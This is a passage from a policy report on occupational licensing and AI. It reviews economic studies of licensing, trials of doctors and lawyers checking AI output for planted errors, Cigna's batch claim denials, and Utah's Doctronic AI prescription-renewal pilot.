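Kleiner and Soltas estimate that when a state moves an occupation from no licensing to full licensing, wages rise by 15%, employment falls by about 25% (29% when measured as a difference in logarithms), and workers start their careers about 1.1 years later. The wage estimate is more secure than the employment estimate. When they compared only similar occupations within each state, the wage effect was still about 14%, but the fall in employment shrank to about 8% and was no longer statistically significant.

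They then infer customers' gains or losses from total spending on the occupation, and workers' gains or losses from how many people still choose it. If customers value the extra quality highly enough, spending doesn't fall even though the price has risen. By this method, they estimate that licensing destroys about 12% of an occupation's total value to workers and customers. Workers bear about 70% of the loss, because higher pay covers only about 60% of the cost of the required training. Customers' willingness to pay more for licensed workers offsets about 80% of the price increase, and their remaining loss is too small to distinguish from zero. The study is therefore stronger evidence that licensing wastes workers' time than that it harms customers. It assumes that customers know how good an occupation's workers are on average, even if they can't tell one worker from another.

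These estimates cover occupations that only some states license, such as opticians, so they exclude doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers valued licences more in occupations that were more commonly licensed. If that pattern extends to universally licensed occupations, licensing raises the amount customers will pay there by about 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. This is an extrapolation, because no state has unlicensed doctors to compare, but it is a good reason not to apply the 12% loss to medicine or law.

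The evidence on the supply of doctors is less direct. *Occupational Licensing US and International* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes Gottlieb and Nicholson, who report that the United States has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. From 1980 to 2025 the US population grew by 50%, but first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by 34%, and in 2025 those schools had 2.3 applicants for each place. The figures on places omit osteopathic schools, which also train physicians. Limited funding for hospital training posts also holds down the number of doctors, so licensing is not the only cause of the shortage.

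### How brokers' commissions pay for wasted time

A restriction can raise prices without making the people it protects rich. Hsieh and Moretti (2003), in *Can Free Entry Be Inefficient?*, studied real estate agents, who typically charged a 6% commission whatever the price of the house. The commission is $12,000 on a $200,000 house and $24,000 on a $400,000 house, though the second sale need not take twice the work. Because a licence is easy to get, the higher commission draws more people into the job in a city where houses cost $400,000 than in one where they cost $200,000. In theory, they keep coming until each agent in the expensive city sells half as many houses as an agent in the cheaper one and earns no more.

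The data fit this theory. Hsieh and Moretti found that as house prices rose, agents sold fewer houses per hour worked and their real wages stayed the same. They could not completely rule out that agents in expensive cities offer better service. Homes there sold faster, which could be due to better service or stronger demand.

Economic rent usually just moves money from customers to workers, but here it pays for the time surplus agents spend competing for the same clients, so society loses whatever else they could have done with it.

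Barwick and Pathak (2015), in *The Costs of Free Entry*, simulated the Greater Boston real-estate market with commission rates cut in half. In the simulation, each agent sold 73% more houses, and consumers gained about $2 billion. Actual commissions have hardly moved since the 2024 settlement. A harder licensing exam would reduce the number of agents, but customers would still pay a 6% commission, and each remaining agent would earn more.

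### Quality in home repairs and taxi rides

Higher prices may be worth paying if licensed workers do better work. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, looked for evidence of this on a large platform for home improvement services. The data covered more than a million customer requests from 2015, according to *Research*, an article in the builders' trade magazine JLC. Licences appeared on professionals' profiles at different times, so the economists could separate the effect of displaying a licence from the effect of a professional's other qualities. Customers cared much more about reviews and prices than about licences.

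Farronato and colleagues also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser licensing rules. Stricter rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better reviews or with customers who were more likely to use the platform again. Reviews are a reasonable measure of how well someone painted a fence but a poor measure of electrical work, because a fault inside a wall may not cause a fire until years after the customer writes the review. The platform's reviews may also have partly substituted for licences, which would make licences look less useful there than elsewhere.

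*Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) compares licensed and unlicensed drivers around the border between New York City and New Jersey, and in Houston after the city relaxed its rules. It uses data on how people drove as well as on their ratings. Uber assigns drivers largely by distance, so whether a passenger gets a licensed driver is close to random. The study found no consistent evidence that licensing helped passengers. The drivers who joined in Houston after the change differed markedly from the licensed drivers in age and experience, but their ratings and driving were indistinguishable. Uber already tracks trips and can remove drivers with poor ratings, so the result may apply only where a company watches its workers closely.

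Opponents of licensing often cite counts of studies like these. In the 2015 White House review, only two of twelve studies linked stricter licensing to better quality. The Institute for Justice's *Prior Research Findings* reports that most studies have found either no relationship between licensing and quality or a mixed one. The institute is a law firm that campaigns against licensing, but its list includes studies that favour licensing. A count is a poor guide because it gives a study of florists the same weight as a study of maternal deaths.

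### Quality in medicine

Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, found that requiring midwives to have a licence reduced maternal mortality by 7 to 8% and may have modestly reduced infant deaths. They studied laws that US states and cities introduced at different times between 1900 and 1940. Many midwives then had little formal training, so a requirement to learn basic hygiene could save lives. Stricter rules for people who already have years of training are unlikely to help as much.

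Kiser found a different result using birth records from 1989 to 2021, in states that began to license midwives who were not nurses. Home births rose by 20 to 30%, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. The new licences gave families more choice of provider, whereas the early laws had restricted who could work.

Nurse practitioners are the closest human parallel to an AI system doing part of a doctor's job. They have about half as many years of training as physicians and earn about half as much, but they do many of the same tasks. In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces, let nurse practitioners treat patients without a physician's supervision. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) studied 1.1 million visits to 44 VHA emergency departments between January 2017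 and January 2020.

In the raw figures, within 30 days, 0.8% of the nurse practitioners' patients had a hospital admission that good care should have prevented, compared with 1.4% of the physicians' patients. But the nurse practitioners had treated younger and healthier people. To correct for this, Chan and Chen used the duty roster, which each department set months in advance. They compared patients who came to the same department at similar times, when different numbers of nurse practitioners were working. Patients' age and health did not vary with the roster, so differences in their results probably came from who treated them.

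In the corrected figures, nurse practitioners kept patients in the department 11% longer than physicians did, spent 7% more on their care, and raised preventable admissions by 20%, or about one extra admission for every 400 patients. The difference in deaths was not statistically significant. Chan and Chen estimate that if nurse practitioners treated a quarter of emergency patients, the VHA would spend an extra $129 million a year, even after saving on wages. If they treated only the simplest quarter of cases, the extra cost would be about a fifth of that.

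Performance varied more within each profession than between the two. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperformed a randomly chosen physician up to 38% of the time. Within each profession, a clinician at the 25th percentile of performance cost about $900,000 a year more in medical spending than one at the 75th, about three times the average gap between the professions. Better performers did not earn noticeably more than their colleagues or get harder cases. The main analysis included only 156 nurse practitioners, who worked daytime shifts in emergency departments, so the results may not apply to an ordinary clinic.

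Chan and Chen cite a 2019 study by Alexander and Schnell that supports a wider scope of practice for nurse practitioners. The study covers 1990 to 2014, when some states began letting nurse practitioners prescribe without a physician's oversight. After the change, people reported better mental health, and deaths related to mental illness, including suicides, fell. The gains were concentrated in areas with few psychiatrists. States that relaxed this rule may have expanded mental health care in other ways at about the same time, which could account for some of the measured gains.

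The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. Chan and Chen estimate what happens when a nurse practitioner treats someone whom a physician would otherwise have treated. Alexander and Schnell estimate the effect of a legal change in places where some patients might otherwise have seen no one. A service that makes slightly more mistakes than a doctor is a bad substitute for the doctor, but it may be much better than no treatment.

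### What happens to professionals who cause harm

Licensing is also supposed to protect customers after a professional qualifies, because a board can take the licence away. The United States has more than 1,500 licensing boards, mostly made up of volunteers from the industries they regulate. For *The Licensing Racket* (2025), Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, attended board meetings and drew on hundreds of hours of interviews with board members and applicants. She found that boards protected insiders from competition and overlooked their unethical behaviour, and that boards that wanted to discipline someone lacked the resources to investigate. Her observations are good evidence of how boards reach decisions, but they do not measure how much misconduct boards miss.

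The records on financial advisers allow a better estimate, because US regulators publish advisers' disciplinary histories. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and more than 15% did at some of the largest firms. About half of those caught lost their jobs. A 2016 draft by Egan and colleagues reported that 44% of those who lost their jobs found new ones in financial services. So of every 100 advisers caught, about 72 stayed in the industry, about 50 in the same job and 22 in a new one. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

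These figures leave out undetected misconduct, but they show that registration made risky advisers easy to identify without removing most of them. This weakens one argument for requiring a professional to approve an AI agent's work, which is that a careless professional could lose their licence. A doctor who approves renewals without reading them is much harder to catch than an adviser whose client complains about missing money.

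### From human workers to software

The findings on quality apply only partly to AI, because they compare people with more training to people with less. Licensing laws improved midwifery by making midwives train or by excluding those who had not, but an AI system's mistakes have other causes. Copies of one AI model also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas the nurse practitioners' mistakes varied from person to person. Kleiner and Soltas found that the largest loss from licensing was the time workers spend in training. That loss hardly applies to software, since a developer can train a model once and run many copies.

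The lessons about measurement apply better to AI. An AI service will probably begin with simple cases, as the nurse practitioners did, so its raw results may look better than a doctor's even if it is worse. A fair test would randomly assign similar patients to the AI service or a doctor. The wide variation within professions is also a reason to judge an AI system by its results rather than by a professional title.

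The price studies can help estimate k, the cost of a gate in the net-value test. The table below estimates k for strict rules on nurse practitioners who give children routine check-ups. It applies the White House review's range of price increases to an invented price of $100 for a check-up without those rules.

| Part of k | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added price | $3 | $16 | The review's range of 3 to 16% |
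| Lost check-ups | $6 | $6 | Assumes that for every 97 check-ups that go ahead, 3 worth $200 each beyond their price do not |
| k per check-up | $9 | $22 | |

Assuming a serious mistake costs $20,000, as in the inhaler example, the strict rules are worth their cost if they prevent at least one such mistake in every 900 check-ups at the high end of k, or one in every 2,200 at the low end. Preventing that many is plausible for very sick patients but less so for healthy children. Insurance usually covers these check-ups in full, so families would pay the added price mainly through their premiums, and they would miss check-ups mostly because of a shortage of appointments.

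For an AI service, k could be much larger. The 3 to 16% range comes from comparing markets in which people do all the work, but software may do some of it for almost nothing. If the routine part of a $100 check-up accounted for half the price, an AI service might be able to do that part safely for $5. A rule requiring a person to do it would then add $45 to the cost, nearly three times the highest price increase in the table. Whether the rule was worth $45 would depend on how many of the AI system's mistakes a licensed person would catch, which none of these studies measured.

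## Experiments on licensed people checking AI work

Many of the legal gates for AI agents rely on human sign-off, which means a licensed person must approve each act an AI system proposes. Experiments can measure how many of the system's mistakes that person catches, which is the term c in the net-value test. Most of the available experiments involve doctors.

The main reason to expect a low c is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should reject it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military attributed it to limited attention. Someone with several things to watch gives less attention to the one that is usually right.

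Researchers measure automation bias by giving reviewers cases with AI output, some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how often they accept the wrong output. Doctors also make mistakes without AI, so a good trial either includes a control group that sees unaltered output or records each doctor's opinion before showing the AI's answer.

### Doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those physicians' top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the control group. If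 these averages cover all six cases, and the groups did equally well on the three with unaltered suggestions, the physicians given errors were right in only about 62% of the other three. NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Under a sign-off rule, everyone would see the AI's answer, so accuracy could be even lower.

Experience helped somewhat in the 2023 mammogram experiment. When the AI was wrong, inexperienced readers were right only about 20% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that very experienced readers were right 45.5% of the time when the AI was wrong, down from 82.3% when it was right. The AI's first ten suggestions were always correct, so the 27 radiologists had a reason to trust it before the errors began. A reviewer would have the same reason to trust an AI agent that had renewed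 prescriptions without error for three months.

Those doctors used advice to make a diagnosis. In a simulation published in 2025, which is closer to sign-off, 20 primary care physicians edited AI drafts of replies to patients. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that four of the 18 drafts contained errors and that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each one. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) gives the range as 13 to 15, so only 25 to 35% of the physicians dealt with a given error adequately. The physicians sent 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

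### Google's test of remote oversight

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google system that interviews a patient by text but must not give individual medical advice. The system then writes a note and a draft message with a diagnosis and a plan. A physician reads these beside the full transcript, edits them, and decides whether to send the message. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and less experienced doctors conducted the same interviews for comparison, and the overseeing physicians did not know who or what had written each note.

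The system's top diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, well ahead of both human groups. The overseers accepted its message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios, but independent physicians judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 scenarios and made it worse in 13. The overseers did consistently correct invented details, probably because they could compare the note with the transcript on the same screen. Misinterpreted symptoms are harder to check this way.

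These results may underrate the overseers. Some told the researchers they wanted to contact the patient directly, which the software did not allow. The independent physicians may also have had different ideas about what a good note contains.

### What makes a reviewer trust a wrong answer

A common proposal is to make AI systems show their sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians, who answered dermatology questions, saw an AI system's answer with citations, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their right answer 64.6% of the time. They did so 92% of the time when they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but 34.8% of the time when they thought at least one did.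 These last two percentages are imprecise because they come from only 25 and 23 decisions, but the gap between them is very large.

Trusting the citations was reasonable, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where a citation seemed to support it and on 65.8% of the others. These figures imply that it was right on about 88% of the questions in that comparison, so the physicians might have scored higher by copying every answer. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still catch some of its errors, but only if they can tell when to disagree with it.

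How physicians and AI work together also affects the results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% on written cases with access to an AI model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases but had the physician and the AI assess each one separately. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed, and critiqued each diagnosis. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

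This is good evidence that doctors can use AI well, but not that their review made the AI safer. The AI alone scored at least as high as either group, and the researchers planted no errors. Physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they consulted the AI as a second opinion. The AI's second opinion also wasn't fully independent. In a sample of cases where the physician answered first, the AI's list included all of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

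Some reviewers resist AI errors much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists saw a wrong AI prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. Adopting the AI's error made them less accurate in only 12 of those. They examined the tissue themselves, so they had evidence that did not come from the AI.

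People checking AI work can still accept a wrong answer when they have the evidence to judge it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, which is hard to do by eye. They changed their answer to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify.

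AI can also help reviewers decide which cases to check most closely. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted mammograms by risk so that radiologists could read most of them once instead of twice and save the second reading for the women rated most likely to have cancer. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, and required 44% fewer readings.

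### Warnings that clinicians ignore

The attention problem remains when AI checks people's work. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied 9,691 patients in a 2025 trial at 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health. An AI system checked the work of clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert, and judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. The clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of the cases, and the experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6%.

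Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. An earlier study of Penda's clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the AI. Fewer errors do not necessarily make patients measurably healthier within two weeks.

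Other evidence from real workplaces supports this. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that software could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits. Busy people find it easier to accept a finished draft or ignore an alert, so a gate is more reliable if the act cannot go ahead until someone resolves the disagreement.

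### Lawyers and invented citations

In law, the best-known evidence comes from court records. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing each year despite court penalties. Some came from people without lawyers. An invented case is one of the easiest AI errors to detect, because a lawyer only has to look it up. The filings show that checks fail, but the failure rate is unknown because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing.

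Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the checking. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, found 84.4% of the errors planted in excerpts from legal briefs. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. A lawyer using it would still have to look up every flagged citation, and might stop checking after several false alarms. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) suggests that people check AI output more after seeing it fail. In its survey of 380 law students in India, those who had come across fabricated citations said they verified AI output more often.

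### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A sign-off also depends on the reviewer's ability to do the work unaided. A 2025 Polish study followed 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel that can find growths before they become cancer. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

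*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before AI and 39.5% with it. After the AI was removed, their rate was not significantly different from their rate before AI. Experienced doctors' rates hardly changed.

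The two studies conflict less than they seem. The Norwegian study's margin of error allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23% among experienced doctors, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, although the studies counted different growths. Skill loss is therefore possible but unproven. Clinics could guard against it cheaply by having reviewers handle some cases without AI and tracking their results.

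### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Reviewers in trials know that researchers are studying them and usually have time to read, so they may check more carefully than reviewers in ordinary work. Many states require a medical review before an insurer denies a claim. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used software to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and flag mismatches. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

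Internal documents showed that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if she had spent eight hours every working day on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment of routine claims and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. But the company had a financial reason to prefer quick denials. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, often as much as the claim itself, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed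 after Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test, and an outside reviewer found that the test was medically necessary.

The software was a simple matching system, much less capable than a current AI agent. Better software would not have fixed the problem, which was in the review. In March 2025, a federal judge let part of a class action against Cigna proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, allowing the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still exchanging evidence in August 2026, according to a joint filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026).

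### How many cases one person can read

If a proper review takes t minutes, a reviewer who works eight hours a day can check at most 480 ÷ t cases. With more cases than that, the average time per case falls below t. The table applies this to an AI service that handles 10,000 cases a day. Only the two-minute figure is invented.

| Time per case | Basis | Most cases per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed |
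|---|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | Diagnosing a written case with AI, in the trial by Everett and colleagues | 43 | 233 |
| 2 minutes | Checking a simple renewal against the patient's chart | 240 | 42 |
| 1.2 seconds | Cigna's average | 24,000 | 1 |

A regulator could use this limit without judging any medical decision. If a doctor approves 1,000 renewals in an eight-hour day, each takes under 29 seconds on average, and the regulator can see from the computer's records whether the doctor opened the charts. At $180 an hour, two minutes of a doctor's time costs $6, so the $30 fee in the inhaler example could easily pay for a real check.

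Careful review limits how much labour AI can save. Overseeing Google's system took about 60% as long as a full text consultation, so a doctor could oversee five consultations in the time it takes to conduct three. Automatic controls, such as those on trading orders, do not impose this limit.

### Estimating c

The trials suggest that c varies widely with the task and the reviewer's working conditions.

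| Task | Response to wrong AI output | Rough value of c |
|---|---|---|
| Signing batches without opening files | No real review | About 0 |
| Rating mammograms | 20 to 46% rated correctly, depending on experience | 20–46% |
| Editing draft messages to patients | 25 to 35% of physicians corrected a given error | 25–35% |
| Diagnosing written cases with optional AI | About 62% diagnosed correctly | Up to 62% |
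| Answering dermatology questions before seeing the AI's answer | 65% of right answers kept | Up to 65% |

The last figure is an upper limit because it leaves out cases where the physician was wrong to begin with. None of these trials tested prescription renewals, so 30% is only a cautious guess for a doctor who reads each renewal.

The inhaler example assumed that the doctor catches 50% of the agent's errors (c = 50%). If c is 30% and the other numbers are unchanged, the doctor's approval is still worth $80 per renewal (0.02 × 0.3 × $20,000 − $40). If the doctor signs without reading, the approval loses $40 per renewal. If the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the doctor has to catch more than 40% of the errors to justify the cost.

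The test also leaves out the harm a reviewer can do by changing correct output, as Google's overseers sometimes did. With c at 30%, the doctor catches 6 errors in every 1,000 renewals. Catching them is worth $120,000, and the review costs $40,000. If the doctor also introduces 4 equally harmful errors, the net benefit falls to zero.

Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In most of the planted-error trials, between a fifth and a half of the AI's output was wrong, so they may overstate the share of errors a reviewer would catch when checking a system that rarely makes them. Telling reviewers how often the system fails, and on which kinds of case, would help them decide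 where to spend their time.

A sign-off is most likely to be a real check if the reviewer has few enough cases to read each one, forms an opinion from the patient's chart before seeing the AI's answer, and can refuse to sign without being penalised. Whether sign-off works in a particular clinic still has to be measured. A high rate of agreement between doctor and AI, like the one publicised for Utah's renewal pilot, could mean that the AI is excellent or that the doctor isn't paying attention.

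These can be told apart by planting errors. Airport security agencies test their staff by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. A clinic could put 50 faulty renewals into a doctor's queue over several months and block any that the doctor approved. If the doctor caught 15, the estimate of c would be 30%, give or take about 13 percentage points.

This method works only with errors that experts agree are errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes why this is difficult for hiring software in the European Union, where overseers must protect applicants' rights but the law has no single statistical measure of a fair decision. A law firm could plant an invented citation in a draft and see whether the lawyer removes it, but testing the lawyer's review of an agent's strategy would be much harder, because good lawyers often disagree about strategy.

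## Deployed systems: supervised pilots and use without a licence

Since December 2025, Utah residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system made by the start-up Doctronic. Doctors check its decisions closely at first and less closely as it builds a track record. Most people who ask AI medical or legal questions use general chatbots, which no licensing body supervises.

### A promise not to enforce

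Utah allows Doctronic's software to renew prescriptions without a licence under the state's regulatory sandbox, through which the state can set a rule aside for a company for up to a year at a time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, lets the system authorise a renewal directly to a pharmacist. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to pursue the company for unlicensed practice if it keeps to the terms. Federal law still applies, patients can still sue, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

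Each renewal carries the name and identifier of a licensed doctor, which pharmacies and insurers normally require. But the division promised not to discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is being the named prescriber. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that promise. The doctor could still face a malpractice claim, but the threat of losing a licence is one of the main reasons to want a doctor's name on a prescription.

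A renewal costs $4. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification company and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the Surescripts network for a more recent version of the prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in health. It can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle a controlled drug. It must refer complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor too. Doctronic agreed to tell pharmacists that AI produced the renewal, which federal prescription rules do not require.

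The original list had 192 drugs, including albuterol, the American name for the salbutamol in the daughter's inhaler. The state has since removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

The signed agreement sets out three phases of review:

- In phase one, a doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
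- In phase two, a doctor reviews every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone out.
- In phase three, doctors review a monthly sample of 5 to 10% of renewals.

The state later slowed phase one by requiring 250 filled prescriptions and officials' approval before each group of drugs can leave it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. The pilot's initial term ended in October 2026, but Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described it as still running on 1 December.

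### The five-month results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The table scales the published percentages to 1,000 cases.

| Outcome | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor accepted the renewal | 43 |
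| AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor accepted it on the information available | 22 |
| AI passed the case on, and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, and the doctor thought it too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97%. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who had a reason to want the pilot to succeed. The state has since begun an independent review.

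The 97% figure has another weakness. A second doctor reviewed a renewal only if the first had questioned it, so the second opinion could raise but not lower the agreement rate. A fairer test would also send some accepted renewals to a second doctor, who might find problems the first missed.

The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, they might see nothing wrong. Automation bias could lead them to miss other mistakes. If, as in the inhaler example, the system makes a serious error in 2% of renewals and doctors catch 30% of those errors, 250 renewals would contain about five serious errors. The doctors would probably catch one or two, so the agreement rate would still look excellent.

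The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This comparison is better than an agreement rate alone because doctors often differ about renewals. It suggests that the AI's decisions were not unusual, but it does not measure whether patients stayed well.

The small number of patients also limits what the pilot can establish. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports 2,317 refill requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600, based on data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. That is about a quarter, well below the 72% in the May results. The two figures probably count different things, since a request can fail before any medical decision, for example if the software cannot read the label. If only completed renewals count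 towards the state's threshold of 250 per drug group, at most two groups could have reached it by the end of September.

Even 250 renewals without a serious error would be weak evidence of safety. As a rule of thumb, if no errors are found in n cases, we can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n, or 1.2% for 250 cases. In the inhaler example, a doctor's approval was worth its cost unless the AI's error rate fell below 0.4%. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 750 renewals without a serious error, and more if reviewers miss errors.

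About three months into the pilot, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, but officials judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Doctronic must report the bad outcomes it learns about, but it may not hear about some of them, because a patient who falls ill two months after a prescription renewal may never connect the two, or may tell only the hospital.

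The state had no robust evidence of benefits either, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases. It had heard anecdotes about the system helping patients in several languages and at night. If almost a third of the AI's referrals were unnecessary, its caution made some patients wait for a doctor without needing to. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would help patients whom it would otherwise refer unnecessarily, but earlier results would then be a less reliable guide to its safety.

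### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the board's head and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news. They argued that renewing a prescription requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and adjust the dose if necessary.

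The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. They also suggested that board members should have discussed the letter in a public meeting. But they invited the board to review the pilot's data, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group.

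The state's reply addressed the objection to phase one but not to the later phases, when renewals would go out before a doctor had seen them. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected specifically to this, arguing that a refill request may be a chance to notice a worsening condition.

Doctors have a financial stake in this argument, since a patient who can renew for $4 may skip a paid visit. But Public Citizen, a consumer group that does not sell consultations, raised the same concern in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026). Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a commentary in a medical journal, adds that patients in the pilot could miss the preventive care they get when an expired prescription brings them to a doctor. The pilot may most benefit patients who could not get such a visit anyway.

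In March the commentary had also objected that there were no plans for an independent evaluation and that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. In response, the state arranged for outsiders to validate the company's data and asked for changes to the terms. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who had criticised the contract, is now on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers. The board did not get the suspension it wanted, but concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards led to tighter rules on particular drugs.

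### Renewing without the full medical record

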